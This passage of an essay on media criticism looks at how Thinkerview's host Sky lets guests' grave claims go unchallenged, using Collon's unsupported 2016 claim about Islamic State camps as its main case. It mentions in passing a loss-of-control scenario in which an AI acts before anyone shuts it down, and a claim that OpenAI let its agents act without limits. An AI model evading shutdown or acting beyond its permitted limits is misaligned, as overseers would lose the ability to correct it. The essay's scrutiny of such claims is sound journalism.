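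Asking "how, exactly?" falls somewhere in between. It pushes the guest further into his scenario, but it also makes him break it into steps that a listener can doubt one at a time. Someone asking Yampolskiy this would want to know what the AI does first, who could see it happening, and why nobody shuts it down.

The clearest account of how Sky handled a grave claim concerns the Islamic State rather than AI. In 2016 the Belgian essayist Michel Collon claimed on Thinkerview that Saudi Arabia was paying for camps where the CIA trained European supporters of the group. Vescera reports that Collon offered no proof and that nobody pressed him for any. So viewers weren't told where the camps were, how Collon knew about them, or who else had confirmed the claim, though each question would have taken only seconds to ask.

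### Whether guests go unchallenged

Vescera argues more generally that Sky's lack of rigour with some guests can amplify misinformation and leave out context. He cites Clément Parot of France Info, who thinks the loose format lends credibility to views that don't deserve it. Vescera also grants that many of the guests are respected academics and officials, and Collon's is the only unchallenged claim he describes in any detail. One interview from 2016 is enough to show that Sky has let a claim go unchallenged, but not how often this happens or whether Sky was as lenient with Alexandre a year later.

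Thinkerview's defenders reply that long, uninterrupted answers let viewers judge for themselves. I think this is largely true for arguments. Someone who hears every premise of the case for loss of control can find the weak one without Sky's help, which would be more difficult with interruptions and hardly possible from a ninety-second clip.

It doesn't work for facts that viewers have no way of checking. Collon could have talked about secret camps for five hours and his audience would have been no better placed to tell whether they existed. The same goes for a guest who says he knows what an AI company has in its laboratory. There the interviewer has to ask for the source, because he is the only person who can. (CaptainFact's flags come too late for that.)

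Sky's critics tend to compare him with an ideal journalist, but ordinary journalists don't always do better. Jordan told Cerf, who works for a national newspaper and signs his name, that OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted. METR's findings had been public for over a month by then, but the next question in the published interview is about calls to slow AI down.
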